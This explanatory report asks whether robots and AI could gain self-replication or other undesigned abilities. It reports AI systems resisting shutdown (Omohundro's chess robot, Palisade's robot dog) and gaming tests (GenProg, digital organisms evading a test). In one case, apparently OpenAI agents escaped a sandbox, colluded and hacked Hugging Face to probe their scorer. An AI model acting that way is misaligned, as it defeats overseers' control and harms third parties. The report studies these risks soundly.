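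The same thing could happen with larger robots. For example, a manufacturer might build an assembly robot from plug-in motors, joints and computers so that customers can easily replace broken parts. If the robot is skilled enough to assemble other products from such modules, it can probably assemble a copy of itself. Its designers might never have discussed replication. The robot could even gain this ability years later, if a supplier starts selling the one part that customers previously had to make by hand.

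But a robot like this depends on its supplier as much as Cornell's cubes depended on their feeding stations. Because the robot does so little for itself, a designer could more easily give it the ability to replicate without meaning to, but the robot is also less dangerous.

The contributor also argues that the chemical-fed factory, which can't copy itself but can make the blocks, would be the more useful machine to a government trying to build a complete nanotechnology industry. The contributor therefore concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a way to judge the risk of accidents or abuse.

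This seems right about abuse. Phoenix also thought that people should worry less about runaway replicators than about factories that could make huge numbers of powerful weapons, none of which would need to replicate. But "worthless" is too strong for accidents, because a machine that can copy itself from common materials can turn one mistake into thousands. The risk depends partly on how easily a replicator can get what it needs. A robot that needs a particular company's cassettes can multiply only while somebody delivers them, but one that could live on scrap metal and sunlight would be much harder to stop, even with the limits that Freitas found on how fast replicators can spread.

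### Frog cells that sweep up copies

The best real example of replication that nobody designed into a machine comes from biology. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) used stem cells from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, to make clusters popularly called xenobots, after the frog.

When the researchers removed the cells from a day-old frog embryo, about 3,000 of them stuck together in a ball. After three days the ball grew cilia, tiny beating hairs, and could soon swim. A xenobot lives for 10 to 14 days on energy stored in the frog's egg and then falls apart. The researchers did not alter the frog's genes.

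To get copies, the researchers put 12 xenobots in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed some of the cells into piles. The cells in each pile stuck together, and a pile of at least 50 could develop into a new xenobot over five days. The researchers then moved the offspring to a fresh dish of loose cells, where they could build offspring of their own. No offspring formed in a dish of loose cells without xenobots, so the swimming was necessary.

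In earlier experiments, xenobots had swept artificial particles into piles as a side effect of moving around. To get replication, the team replaced those particles with stem cells. The earlier xenobots could presumably have made copies, given the right material. The lesson is much like that of the two desktop factories, except that somebody has actually done the xenobot experiment.

Xenobots also replicate without some of the parts that a replicator is supposed to need. Kriegman and colleagues found nothing in them that corresponds separately to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller and description. A xenobot can build another just by pushing loose cells together, without reading a plan, because each cell already contains the frog's DNA and the machinery to use it. So the Center's requirement for a complete set of plans does not apply to replicators whose parts already contain the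 plans.

The ordinary round xenobots soon stopped replicating. In four of five trials they produced only one generation of offspring, and in the fifth they produced two. Each generation was smaller and less numerous than the one before, until the offspring were too small to swim.

The team then looked for a better shape with an evolutionary algorithm, much like the Cornell group's. The algorithm simulated a group of nine xenobots of each shape and scored the shape by how many generations they produced. After 49 searches, the best shape the researchers could make was a C with a narrow mouth, which collected loose cells and held them together. In a University of Vermont press release, Kriegman compared it to Pac-Man and said a human engineer would not have thought of it.

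The researchers carved the C-shaped xenobots by hand with a fine hot wire and forceps. In three trials, these xenobots produced two, three and four generations. A fungal infection ended the trial that produced two. There were only eight trials in all, but the difference between the shapes was statistically significant.

The C-shaped xenobots had round offspring, so the better design was not inherited. The C shape helped mainly because C-shaped parents made larger offspring, which gave the line a better start. Someone would have to carve each new generation with a hot wire to keep the advantage.

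The researchers produced the improved version deliberately, by telling the program to look for replication. But in earlier work, computers had also designed xenobots that were better at sweeping up particles. Those xenobots might also replicate better if they swim among stem cells instead. Engineers who wanted only an efficient cleaner could therefore improve its ability to replicate without knowing it could replicate at all.

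Even so, xenobots are poor evidence that a metal robot could start copying itself in the same way. The loose cells in the experiments came from pools of material from 30 embryos. One embryo provides enough cells for one full-sized xenobot, so the researchers could have made about 30 directly. They also had to change dishes, keep the temperature suitable and remove contamination. In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Kriegman says that making a self-replicating xenobot required careful planning, design and construction.

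Kriegman and colleagues suggest that the supply of cells could grow, because a female frog can lay thousands of eggs a day and frogs reproduce. But that growth would depend on the frogs, which already replicate without help.

Unlike frog cells, most robot parts cannot assemble themselves into a new robot. Motors and circuit boards left in a pile do not join together. Columbia University's magnetic links are more like cells, but even they never formed a pyramid when they moved at random. Accidental replication would become more plausible if engineers made parts that could sort, connect and repair themselves, because the robot would then have less to do.

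### Would a robot have a reason to copy itself?

Xenobots have no nervous system, so they don't need a goal to replicate. But a program-controlled assembly robot could have all the parts and plans for a copy of itself and never build one, unless somebody told it to or copying helped with a task it already had.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thought that many goals would give a robot a reason to replicate. Omohundro (2008) argues that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these aims into it, because they follow from the goal of winning at chess. A robot that plans ahead has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't win games if it no longer exists.

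A copy is insurance against destruction. If a robot has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed in a year, and a copy elsewhere faces the same risk independently, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent. With three robots, the chance of losing all of them is 0.1 per cent. The copies could also share the work. In an earlier paper, Omohundro (2007) likewise argued that the drive for self-preservation promotes replication. By "drive" he means a tendency that comes from pursuing a goal, which does not require the machine to feel anything.

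This reasoning applies only to a machine that considers more than its immediate task. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, examined 200 million chess positions a second, but it could not have chosen to copy itself because it considered only chess moves. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems site, identifies another assumption, that the goal always justifies the means. If a robot has rules that outweigh its goal, or if its goal includes obeying its owner, copying itself may no longer be the best plan.

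Omohundro's chess robot copies itself onto computers that already exist, but building a second body takes motors, chips and a great deal of work. A robot that washes the dishes in one house would usually finish sooner by washing them than by building an assistant. Copying its body makes more sense for a robot with a very large or open-ended task, such as making as much steel as possible.

If a robot had a reason to copy itself, the calculation of five independent accidents would no longer apply, because it assumes that each missing ability turns up by chance. A robot that could plan might look for what it lacked. It could search for its own design, order motors from a shop or persuade a person to do the difficult assembly. It still couldn't make chips, but it might be able to buy them if it had money and nobody questioned the order. Its designers would have given it a goal and enough freedom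 to acquire the ability to replicate, without building in that ability themselves.

Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and co-founded iRobot, had a much calmer view of robots. In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks (2002) points out that an animal must eat, drink and breathe to stay alive, while a humanoid robot gets its electricity from a wall socket, so nothing pushes it to find or save energy. He also observes that robots and simulations of life have not "taken off by themselves" as living things do. Even the self-copying computer programs he describes began with one that the biologist Tom Ray wrote to copy itself.

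Brooks suspected that researchers were missing some basic mathematical idea about living things. He also repeated a story from his colleague Patrick Winston, whose pet raccoon was clever enough with its paws to undo fasteners and steal food. Winston never wondered whether raccoons would one day build a robot raccoon, and Brooks used the story to ask whether humans are clever enough to build a machine like themselves. The story also suggests caution about robots with good hands, since being able to handle parts well does not mean knowing how to design and make them.

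But in *Flesh, robots and God*, a 2002 Salon interview, Brooks said he saw no reason why robots with a desire to survive and the ability to reproduce "shouldn't be possible", although nobody knew how to build them. Freitas and Merkle report that his laboratory was trying to build robots that could repair themselves, reproduce, have a metabolism and look for energy. One project was a Lego robot that would assemble a copy of itself, with the motors and small computers supplied. Brooks said in June 2002 that his group was still "a long way from self-reproduction".

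His group's difficulties are better evidence against an accident than his point about wall sockets. Skilled people were trying to combine several of the Center's five abilities and had not managed it, even with the hardest parts supplied. His point about wall sockets shows only that robots don't automatically acquire an animal's needs. Omohundro's chess robot would not need hunger or fear to protect its power supply, because it would do so for the same reason that it protects its queen.

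Designers can also give robots something like a need. Kismet, a robot head in Brooks's laboratory, had a "loneliness" level that fell only when it detected a human face. As the level rose, Kismet's attention shifted towards skin-coloured things and away from toys. An engineer could just as easily give a robot a strong tendency to keep its battery full or avoid damage, and a company might want both in an expensive machine. Either tendency could give a planning robot another reason to keep a spare copy of itself, even though neither is a drive to replicate.

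Brooks and Omohundro disagree most about whether people would have time to react. Brooks told Salon that people will build robots incrementally over decades, decide which behaviours they like and add controls when they don't like "uppity robots". He compared the idea of a lone genius building a monster to somebody building a 747 in a backyard. His argument is convincing for robots' bodies, which need factories, suppliers and years of testing, but less so for the software that controls them, because a company can install a new planning program in 100,000 robots overnight.

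## Have machines gained harmful abilities that nobody designed?

Machines have gained abilities that nobody designed, though most of the known cases did no harm. In the most serious recent case, AI programs that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers in July 2026. Their developers already knew the programs could attack software and were measuring how well they did it.

A design choice can give a machine an ability nobody intended in at least three ways. Designers may reward the wrong thing. They may let a computer search for a design, and the search may use physical effects they had not considered. Or they may train a machine in general skills, which it then applies to tasks they did not have in mind.

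### Rewarding the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks, using a search much like the Cornell group's genetic algorithm. He wanted creatures that could walk, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The program produced tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to get further. If a 20-metre tower fell flat, for example, its middle would move about 10 metres sideways, so it would average one metre per second without walking.

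*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this story and 31 others from researchers. In another, a researcher named Krcah bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the height of their centre of gravity, and some evolved into towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground. Some scored nearly ten times better, still without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and as they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung high into the air.

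GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by a similar kind of search, produced something closer to sabotage. Researchers scored each candidate repair by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the researchers had written the test, it and all the others then got perfect scores. The researchers had to close several loopholes of this kind before GenProg produced working repairs.

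These stories show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, which leaves out the ordinary experiments where the search did what people wanted. They do think a badly chosen score is probably the most common source of surprises in their field.

### The circuit that picked up radio signals

Sims's creatures lived in a simulation, so they could exploit only what he had programmed into it. A search that tests real hardware can exploit far more. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted a circuit that worked without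 one.

He connected ten transistors to a grid of electronic switches. A computer set the switches to form a circuit, measured the output and gave it a score. It then combined and altered the best circuits to make the next generation. The target was 25 kilohertz (kHz), or 25,000 cycles per second.

Layzell first tried rewarding only oscillation, but a network of transistors is extremely unlikely to start oscillating by chance, so the search had nothing to improve on. He therefore also rewarded any strong output, even if it was only noise. For outputs above 60 cycles per second, the score was

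score = *a* + *k* × (*f*min/*f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency over 20 measurements, *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest of those measurements, and *k* is a constant. Everything after *a* is a bonus for a steady signal at the right frequency. For example, a signal that averages 20 kHz but wanders between 19 and 21 kHz earns about 72 per cent of the full bonus.

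In 10 of the 20 runs, the search found a real oscillator within 1 per cent of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. When the researchers examined them with an oscilloscope, they saw a weak signal whose frequency kept changing. The circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The 20 measurements took only two thousandths of a second in total, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

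Nobody had supplied the aerial that a radio needs, so the circuits used the metal tracks on the printed circuit board, which they reached through an open switch. The circuits were so sensitive that many had a higher output voltage when somebody's hand came near.

This capability was clearly unintended, because Layzell had given the circuits no sensor for the signals they could detect. It was also very limited, since the circuits only amplified the signals and would have scored badly in a room without computers.

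Other circuits depended on their surroundings in even odder ways. Some used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of the circuit, and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Some oscillators failed when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In a typical oscillator, replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. If a robot relied on effects like these to copy itself, its copies probably wouldn't work.

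Layzell's search could not find an oscillator made of ten transistors until he rewarded an easier step along the way. It found the radio because amplifying a signal already earned points. Similarly, a search would be unlikely to find a way to turn ore into robots unless designers rewarded many of the steps for other reasons, such as making repairs cheaper at a mine on the Moon.

A robot arm described by Lehman and colleagues also used a physical effect that its designers had overlooked. Researchers used a search program to find different ways for the arm to move a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper so that the arm could not open or close it, and expected the arm only to push the box clumsily. But the program found a way to strike the box that forced the fingers open, and the gripper then closed tightly around it.

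### Robots that carry skills over to new tasks

Newer robots often run on a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs movement commands. Developers train these models on many tasks so that skills will carry over to others. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a robot that has learned to pick up red pencils should be able to pick up blue ones without new training. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) advertise "emergent capabilities" in the title of *π0.7*, their paper on a model from the company Physical Intelligence. The term usually means abilities that appear without anyone training them separately.

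Skills they were not trained in are therefore a selling point for these robots, and no developer could list everything that a successful one might do. So far the robots are less adaptable than this suggests. According to *GAE* (2025), the models often memorise particular movements and do much worse with a new camera angle, an unfamiliar scene or an object that was not in their training. The paper's own model did use its skills in a simulator it had not trained on, but learning to make a motor would be a much larger step.

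Several recent studies test whether such robots use their existing skills safely. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) gave thirteen robot-control models hazardous inputs involving, for example, a person's hand, fire, electricity or a possible fall. Ten model families acted unsafely every time. Another family, Moto, did so 99.92 per cent of the time, and the model OpenVLA did so 95.67 per cent of the time.

These figures sound worse than they are, because a model passed the test only if it kept the robot practically still. Even pulling an arm away from somebody's hand could count as unsafe. The study is good evidence that the models hardly ever stop when they should, but it doesn't show that they would injure somebody 95 times out of 100.

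The results also depend on the robot's skill. *HazardArena* (2026) points out that an incompetent robot can look safer than a capable one because it fails to carry out hazardous instructions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two robots attempt every dangerous task, and one succeeds 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. The second causes four times as much harm, though it is no more willing to obey.

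A robot can also cause damage while doing what it was asked. In one simulated run from *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a robot completed its task but briefly applied too much force. In another, it moved a "bystander", something with no part in the task, and left it out of place. A benchmark that recorded only task completion would have counted both runs as successes. Safety problems also arise in choosing what to do. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) found shortcomings in how sixteen models that choose a robot's next action recognised and responded to risks. Extra training on safety examples improved the decisions of two small models.

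*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes an experiment by Palisade Research that comes closer to Omohundro's chess robot. The group put a language model in charge of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room with a large red button that would shut the dog down. When the model saw somebody press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicitly telling it to allow shutdown made this rarer, but it still happened in simulated trials.

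The model may have been trying to finish its patrol. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team studied an earlier Palisade test that used only software. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it treated as its main goal. When the team made clear that shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. This weakens the case that models have a general drive to survive, but it fits well with Omohundro's argument that machines would resist shutdown for the sake of whatever task they had. The finding doesn't explain why clear instructions failed to remove the behaviour completely in the robot study.

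### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It used a set of tasks called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out a long task) must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had not applied all the safeguards it uses for released models, because it wanted to learn what the models could do.

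Many of the agents found unauthorised ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into systems used by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs and into an account on another service.

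METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports had said that they were trying to steal the answers. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited in the required way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and they searched Hugging Face's systems for clues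 to that check. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The attack resembles GenProg's deletion of files, since both targeted the test instead of doing the task. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The training rewarded some of this cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat again.

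OpenAI also thinks that the agents' communication carried over from other training. It trains some models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them. In rare cases during training, agents without tools for this found their own ways to share information, often after one agent had left itself a note somewhere that others could read. If OpenAI is right, the incident is an example of a general skill spreading to a situation where its designers did not want it.

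METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis. The evidence on motive is stronger, because METR had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. It is still limited, because three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the days around the attack.

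METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop others from taking private data.

### New abilities and unwanted uses

The table separates gaining a new ability from using an old one in an unwanted way.

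| Case | What people wanted | What happened | New ability? | Harm outside the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures | Walking | Falling over | No, any tower can fall | No |
| GenProg | Repaired software | Deleted answer files | No, programs can delete files | No |
| Evolved radio | A steady oscillator | Amplified radio signals | Yes | No |
| Disabled gripper | Pushing a box | Grasping it | Partly, a new way to grasp | No |
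| Robot dog | A patrol | Blocked its own shutdown | No, it used ordinary robot commands | No |
| OpenAI's agents | Solving tasks alone | Attacked another company | Partly, through working together | Yes |

OpenAI's agents are hard to classify. OpenAI was testing them on attacking software, so their skill at it was not accidental. But METR judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar skill would probably not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. OpenAI had tested what each agent could do but had not planned for what a thousand of them could do together.

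The incident does not seem to be a one-off. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had described agents escaping from isolated test environments to cheat. Some of these cases may not have caused harm outside a test.

This evidence makes accidental self-replication more plausible for a robot that can already assemble products from ready-made modules than for one that would have to make its own parts from raw materials. The robot that assembles modules would only have to use that skill to build another robot. The xenobots did something similar when they swept up living cells instead of artificial particles. Turning ore into motors would require a long chain of new abilities, and no machine in the table acquired a chain like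 that. The evolved radio needed little more than an amplifier and an accidental aerial.

### Would testing find the problem first?

Engineers can fairly reply that people discovered most of these behaviours through testing. Sims saw his creatures falling over and changed the simulation so that they had to settle before he measured their speed. The evolved radios never left the laboratory. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and controls from its public ChatGPT service could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the test. It also concluded that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

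But the monitoring was not running, and people missed the warnings they did have. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios reported that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. Early detection helps only if the people who see a warning understand it and have the authority to stop the machine.

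The attack also happened during a test. A test that gives a machine a chance to do something dangerous has to contain the machine. Containment would matter even more for a free-range replicator, because a single escaped machine could multiply.

Simulations are safer but can miss abilities that depend on the physical world. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not realistically have produced their radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which effects to include. Nobody would have thought to include radio waves from a nearby computer. Layzell simulated one of his successful oscillators, including the stray electrical effects he expected, but the simulated version failed to oscillate. Safety tests of robots in simulated kitchens have the same limitation.

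A machine can also behave differently when people test it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate, from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever an organism mutated, he measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms in the main population eventually began to copy themselves faster anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they were not deleted.

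Ofria then made the test inputs vary in the same way as the normal ones. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their copying. If an organism did such a task half the time, it had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. The test selected organisms that could evade it, so they did not need to plan or understand anything.

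He eventually solved the problem by following every family line in the main population and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. He could do this because the whole population was inside his computer, where he could measure and delete any organism immediately. An engineer would find it much harder to do the same with robots scattered across a desert.

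## Does replication make the outcome unpredictable?

Replication alone does not make the outcome unpredictable. If every machine makes an exact copy on a fixed schedule, anyone can calculate how many there will be. Predictions can go wrong for three other reasons. A forecaster may get the rate of copying slightly wrong, and exponential growth magnifies the error. The copies may vary, so that some versions multiply faster than others. Or the machines may affect one another and their surroundings in ways that testing a single machine would not reveal.

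A case can involve some of these and not others. A computer worm released in 1988, the best-documented accident with a replicator, spread out of control even though its copies did not mutate.

### A small error in the rate

Suppose a forecaster thinks a robot population doubles every 12 months, but it really doubles every 11. Starting from one robot, she predicts about a million after 20 years. The true number is 3.7 million, so a one-month error in the doubling time makes the forecast wrong by a factor of 3.5.

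The same forecast looks much better when judged by date. She expects the millionth robot after 20 years, and it arrives after 18 years and four months. If she counts the robots every year and starts again from the true number, her forecast for the next year is only about 6 per cent too low. Exponential growth is therefore hard to forecast far ahead but easy to track if somebody can count the machines and has time to act between counts.

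### The worm that copied itself too often

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a program that could spread across the internet on its own. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal ruling in his criminal case, says he wanted to show that network security was weak. The program, a "worm", could enter a computer through flaws in the mail software or in a program that gave out information about users, through a feature that let users of one computer use another without a password, or by guessing passwords. Morris meant it to spread widely, use little computer time and go unnoticed.

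Several worms on one computer would slow it down and attract attention, so Morris made the worm check whether a computer already had a copy. If it did, the worm would normally not copy itself there. But he worried that programmers would protect their computers by faking a positive result, so he set the worm to copy itself anyway on every seventh positive result. He also expected surplus worms to disappear when people shut down their computers, which typically happened every week or two.

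Whether one in seven is a safe setting depends on how often worms arrive. If a computer restarts every ten days and a worm arrives once a day, the computer collects only one or two surplus copies before each restart. If a worm arrives every five minutes, the computer collects about 41 a day. These rates are invented, but Morris made this kind of mistake. According to the Second Circuit, he underestimated how many times a computer would be checked for an existing copy.

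The number of attempts also rose as the worm spread. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989), who helped take the program apart at MIT, note that a computer with several worms would infect others faster. They also found faults in the check. If several worms reached a clean computer within 5 to 20 seconds of each other, each looked for an established worm and found none. One then took the job of answering later arrivals, and those that failed to get it became immune to future checks. The check could also time out on a slow computer, so it worked less well as the worms slowed the computer down.

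Spafford (1988) studied decompiled versions of the code and describes further faults in *The Internet Worm Program*. In his reading, one worm in seven skipped the check and could never receive the order to quit. A worm that did receive the order kept running until it had tried to guess many of the computer's passwords. Once a worm had infected the main targets on its list, another part of the program led it to infect a nearby computer on every cycle. Spafford thought this could make the number of worms on a local network grow exponentially.

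Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT on the evening of 2 November. By early morning it had reached thousands of computers, and many were too overloaded to do anything else. Morris contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. Eichin and Rochlis traced a warning posted from Harvard at 3:34 a.m., which was stuck at one relay computer for about 20 hours. Many sites had shut down their mail to keep the worm out, which also cut them off from instructions for removing it.

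Programmers at Berkeley had a partial remedy by 5 a.m., and most sites were clear by Friday evening, two days after the release. Even then nobody knew how far the worm had spread. *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), a report for the US General Accounting Office, traces the usual figure of 6,000 computers to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 per cent of MIT's machines. Somebody had applied that percentage to the whole internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files. A court sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

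The worm is good evidence that a capable programmer can badly misjudge a replicator he wrote himself, but weaker evidence that nobody could have predicted the result. Logs at Cornell show tests of the mail attack from 19 October onwards, but testing a break-in on one computer doesn't show how often thousands of worms will try to infect the same machine. A trial on a small, closed network might have shown this. Makers of self-replicating robots would also have more time than Morris had, because robots that take months to build would multiply much more slowly than the worm did.

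### How often copies go wrong

Spafford recalls an older story in which the copies do change. In David Gerrold's novel *When Harlie Was One*, a program called VIRUS spreads from computer to computer by telephone, and its inventor plans to sell a cure called VACCINE. Noise on a phone line then alters VIRUS, and VACCINE stops working.

How likely this is depends on how accurately the machines copy and how many copies they make. After 40 doublings, one machine has become about 1.1 trillion. If one copy in a billion comes out altered, about 1,100 copying errors will have occurred. If the altered machines also replicate at the normal speed, there will be about 22,000 of them on average, because a machine altered early on can have many descendants. If only one copy in 10²⁰ comes out altered, the chance of even one error is about 1 in 90 million.

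Making copying ten times more accurate allows only 3.3 more doublings before an error becomes likely. At one error in 10²⁰ copies, the population could double about 66 times before that point. If the machines were 60-kilogram robots, they would then weigh about a twelfth as much as the Moon, so copying errors would not be a practical concern. But the same number of machines the size of bacteria would weigh only about 100 tonnes.

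An altered machine matters most if it multiplies faster than the rest. If one machine in a billion copies itself twice as fast, its descendants become the majority after about 30 doublings of the ordinary machines. If it copies itself only 10 per cent faster, that takes about 300 doublings, and no population could double that many times without running out of atoms. Small advantages can therefore decide the outcome only in a population that has stopped growing, where new copies replace worn-out machines. If each machine needed replacing about once a year, the type with the 10 per cent advantage would become the majority after a little over 200 years.

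### The error threshold

Too many copying errors also prevent evolution, because they destroy whatever selection has preserved. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit, now called the error threshold, for self-copying molecules in the early 1970s. The same limit applies to any set of instructions that machines copy symbol by symbol.

Let the instructions have *L* symbols, and let *u* be the chance of an error in each one. A copy then comes out with no errors with probability (1 − *u*)*ᴸ*. Let *s* be the advantage of the intact version, meaning that a machine with intact instructions makes *s* copies for every one that an altered machine makes. On average, *s*(1 − *u*)*ᴸ* of those copies are intact. The intact instructions persist if

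*s*(1 − *u*)*ᴸ* > 1

If the left side is below one, the intact version's share of the population shrinks in every generation, even though it is the better design. For small error rates, the condition is approximately *u* < ln *s*/*L*. With a million symbols and an advantage of 2, *u* must stay below about 7 in 10 million.

| Errors per symbol | Copies with no errors | *s*(1 − *u*)*ᴸ* | New errors among 1.1 trillion copies |
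|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 37% | 0.74 | In most copies: the intact version dies out |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 1.8 | In about 100 billion copies |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 2.0 | In about 1.1 billion copies |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | Nearly all | 2.0 | In about 1,100 copies |
| 1 in 10²⁶ | Nearly all | 2.0 | Almost certainly in none |

Evolution needs an error rate between the extremes. At the high rate in the top row, useful changes arise constantly, but later errors wipe them out. The rate in the bottom row is so low that selection has no variation to act on.

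Longer instructions need more accurate copying. For instructions a billion symbols long, the limit would fall to about 7 errors per 10 billion symbols copied. A larger advantage helps little. Even if the intact version left 1,000 times as many copies as the altered ones, the limit would rise only tenfold.

The formula assumes that altered machines all copy at the same slower rate and that errors never cancel each other out. If altered machines cannot copy at all, the intact version has no competitors and survives as long as each intact machine makes more than one intact copy before it wears out.

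Ordinary computers already copy files far more accurately than this threshold requires, so a replicating robot is unlikely to lose its instructions this way unless its designers are careless. The more serious errors are likely to be in its body.

### Probes that wear out

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), the biologist Axel Kowald applies this idea to one version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. A civilisation that sent out one self-replicating space probe could in theory fill the galaxy with copies of it in a few million years. Kowald suggests that the probes break down before that happens.

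Unlike Eigen's threshold, his "error catastrophe" can happen without any change to the instructions. He compares the probe to a ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Ribosomes contain proteins themselves, so inaccurate ribosomes may build even less accurate ones. In models of cells, the error rate settles down if ribosomes are accurate enough, which is what normally happens in living cells. Otherwise, it climbs until the cell can no longer make proteins.

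Kowald's simple model supposes that each generation of probes keeps only a fraction *q* of the previous one's ability to function. After *n* generations the remaining ability is

*S*(*n*) = *qⁿ*

and the time needed to build the next probe is

*T*(*n*) = *k*/(*S*(*n*) − *S*d)

where *S*d is the level at which a probe can no longer build anything, and *k* sets the overall speed. With a loss of 5 per cent per generation, a first copy that takes 500 years, and failure at 10 per cent of the original ability, the line ends after 45 generations. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 years for the next 100. They never get beyond 225 light years.

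Kowald acknowledges that breakdown is certain in this model because *q* is always below one. He argues that real probes would be similar because extra accuracy takes time and equipment, and designers with limited lifespans have little reason to build probes that still work after tens of thousands of years. That is plausible for most designers, but a single exception would be enough to fill the galaxy. Correction can also work, since the simulated robot arm of Kabamba and colleagues kept reproducing once it could sense and correct its errors.

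In Kowald's model, errors make the outcome more predictable, because a line of probes that deteriorates steadily stops at a known distance. The forecast would become less certain if some lines deteriorated more slowly than others and passed the slower rate on to their copies. A line that lost 4 per cent per generation would last 56 generations instead of 45, so the probes that travelled furthest would be the ones that copied themselves more accurately.

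### Parasites that nobody wrote

Variation and interaction together produced surprises in Tierra, a virtual world of self-copying programs that the biologist Tom Ray created around 1990. Ray wrote one ancestor, 80 instructions long, and let it multiply. The computer sometimes flipped a bit in a program's instructions, and when memory filled up, a "reaper" deleted programs, starting with those that were old or made many errors.

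Some of the results were easy to predict. A shorter program takes less time to copy, so selection should favour short ones. *Messenger*, a University of Delaware magazine, reports that the smallest program to appear had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

Ray did not foresee the parasites. According to a description of Tierra in the archive of Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of digital art, they soon evolved and had lost too much of their code to replicate on their own. They survived by using the copying instructions of nearby programs. Other programs became immune to them, and then "hyper-parasites" appeared that stole energy from parasites. "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," Ray told the magazine.

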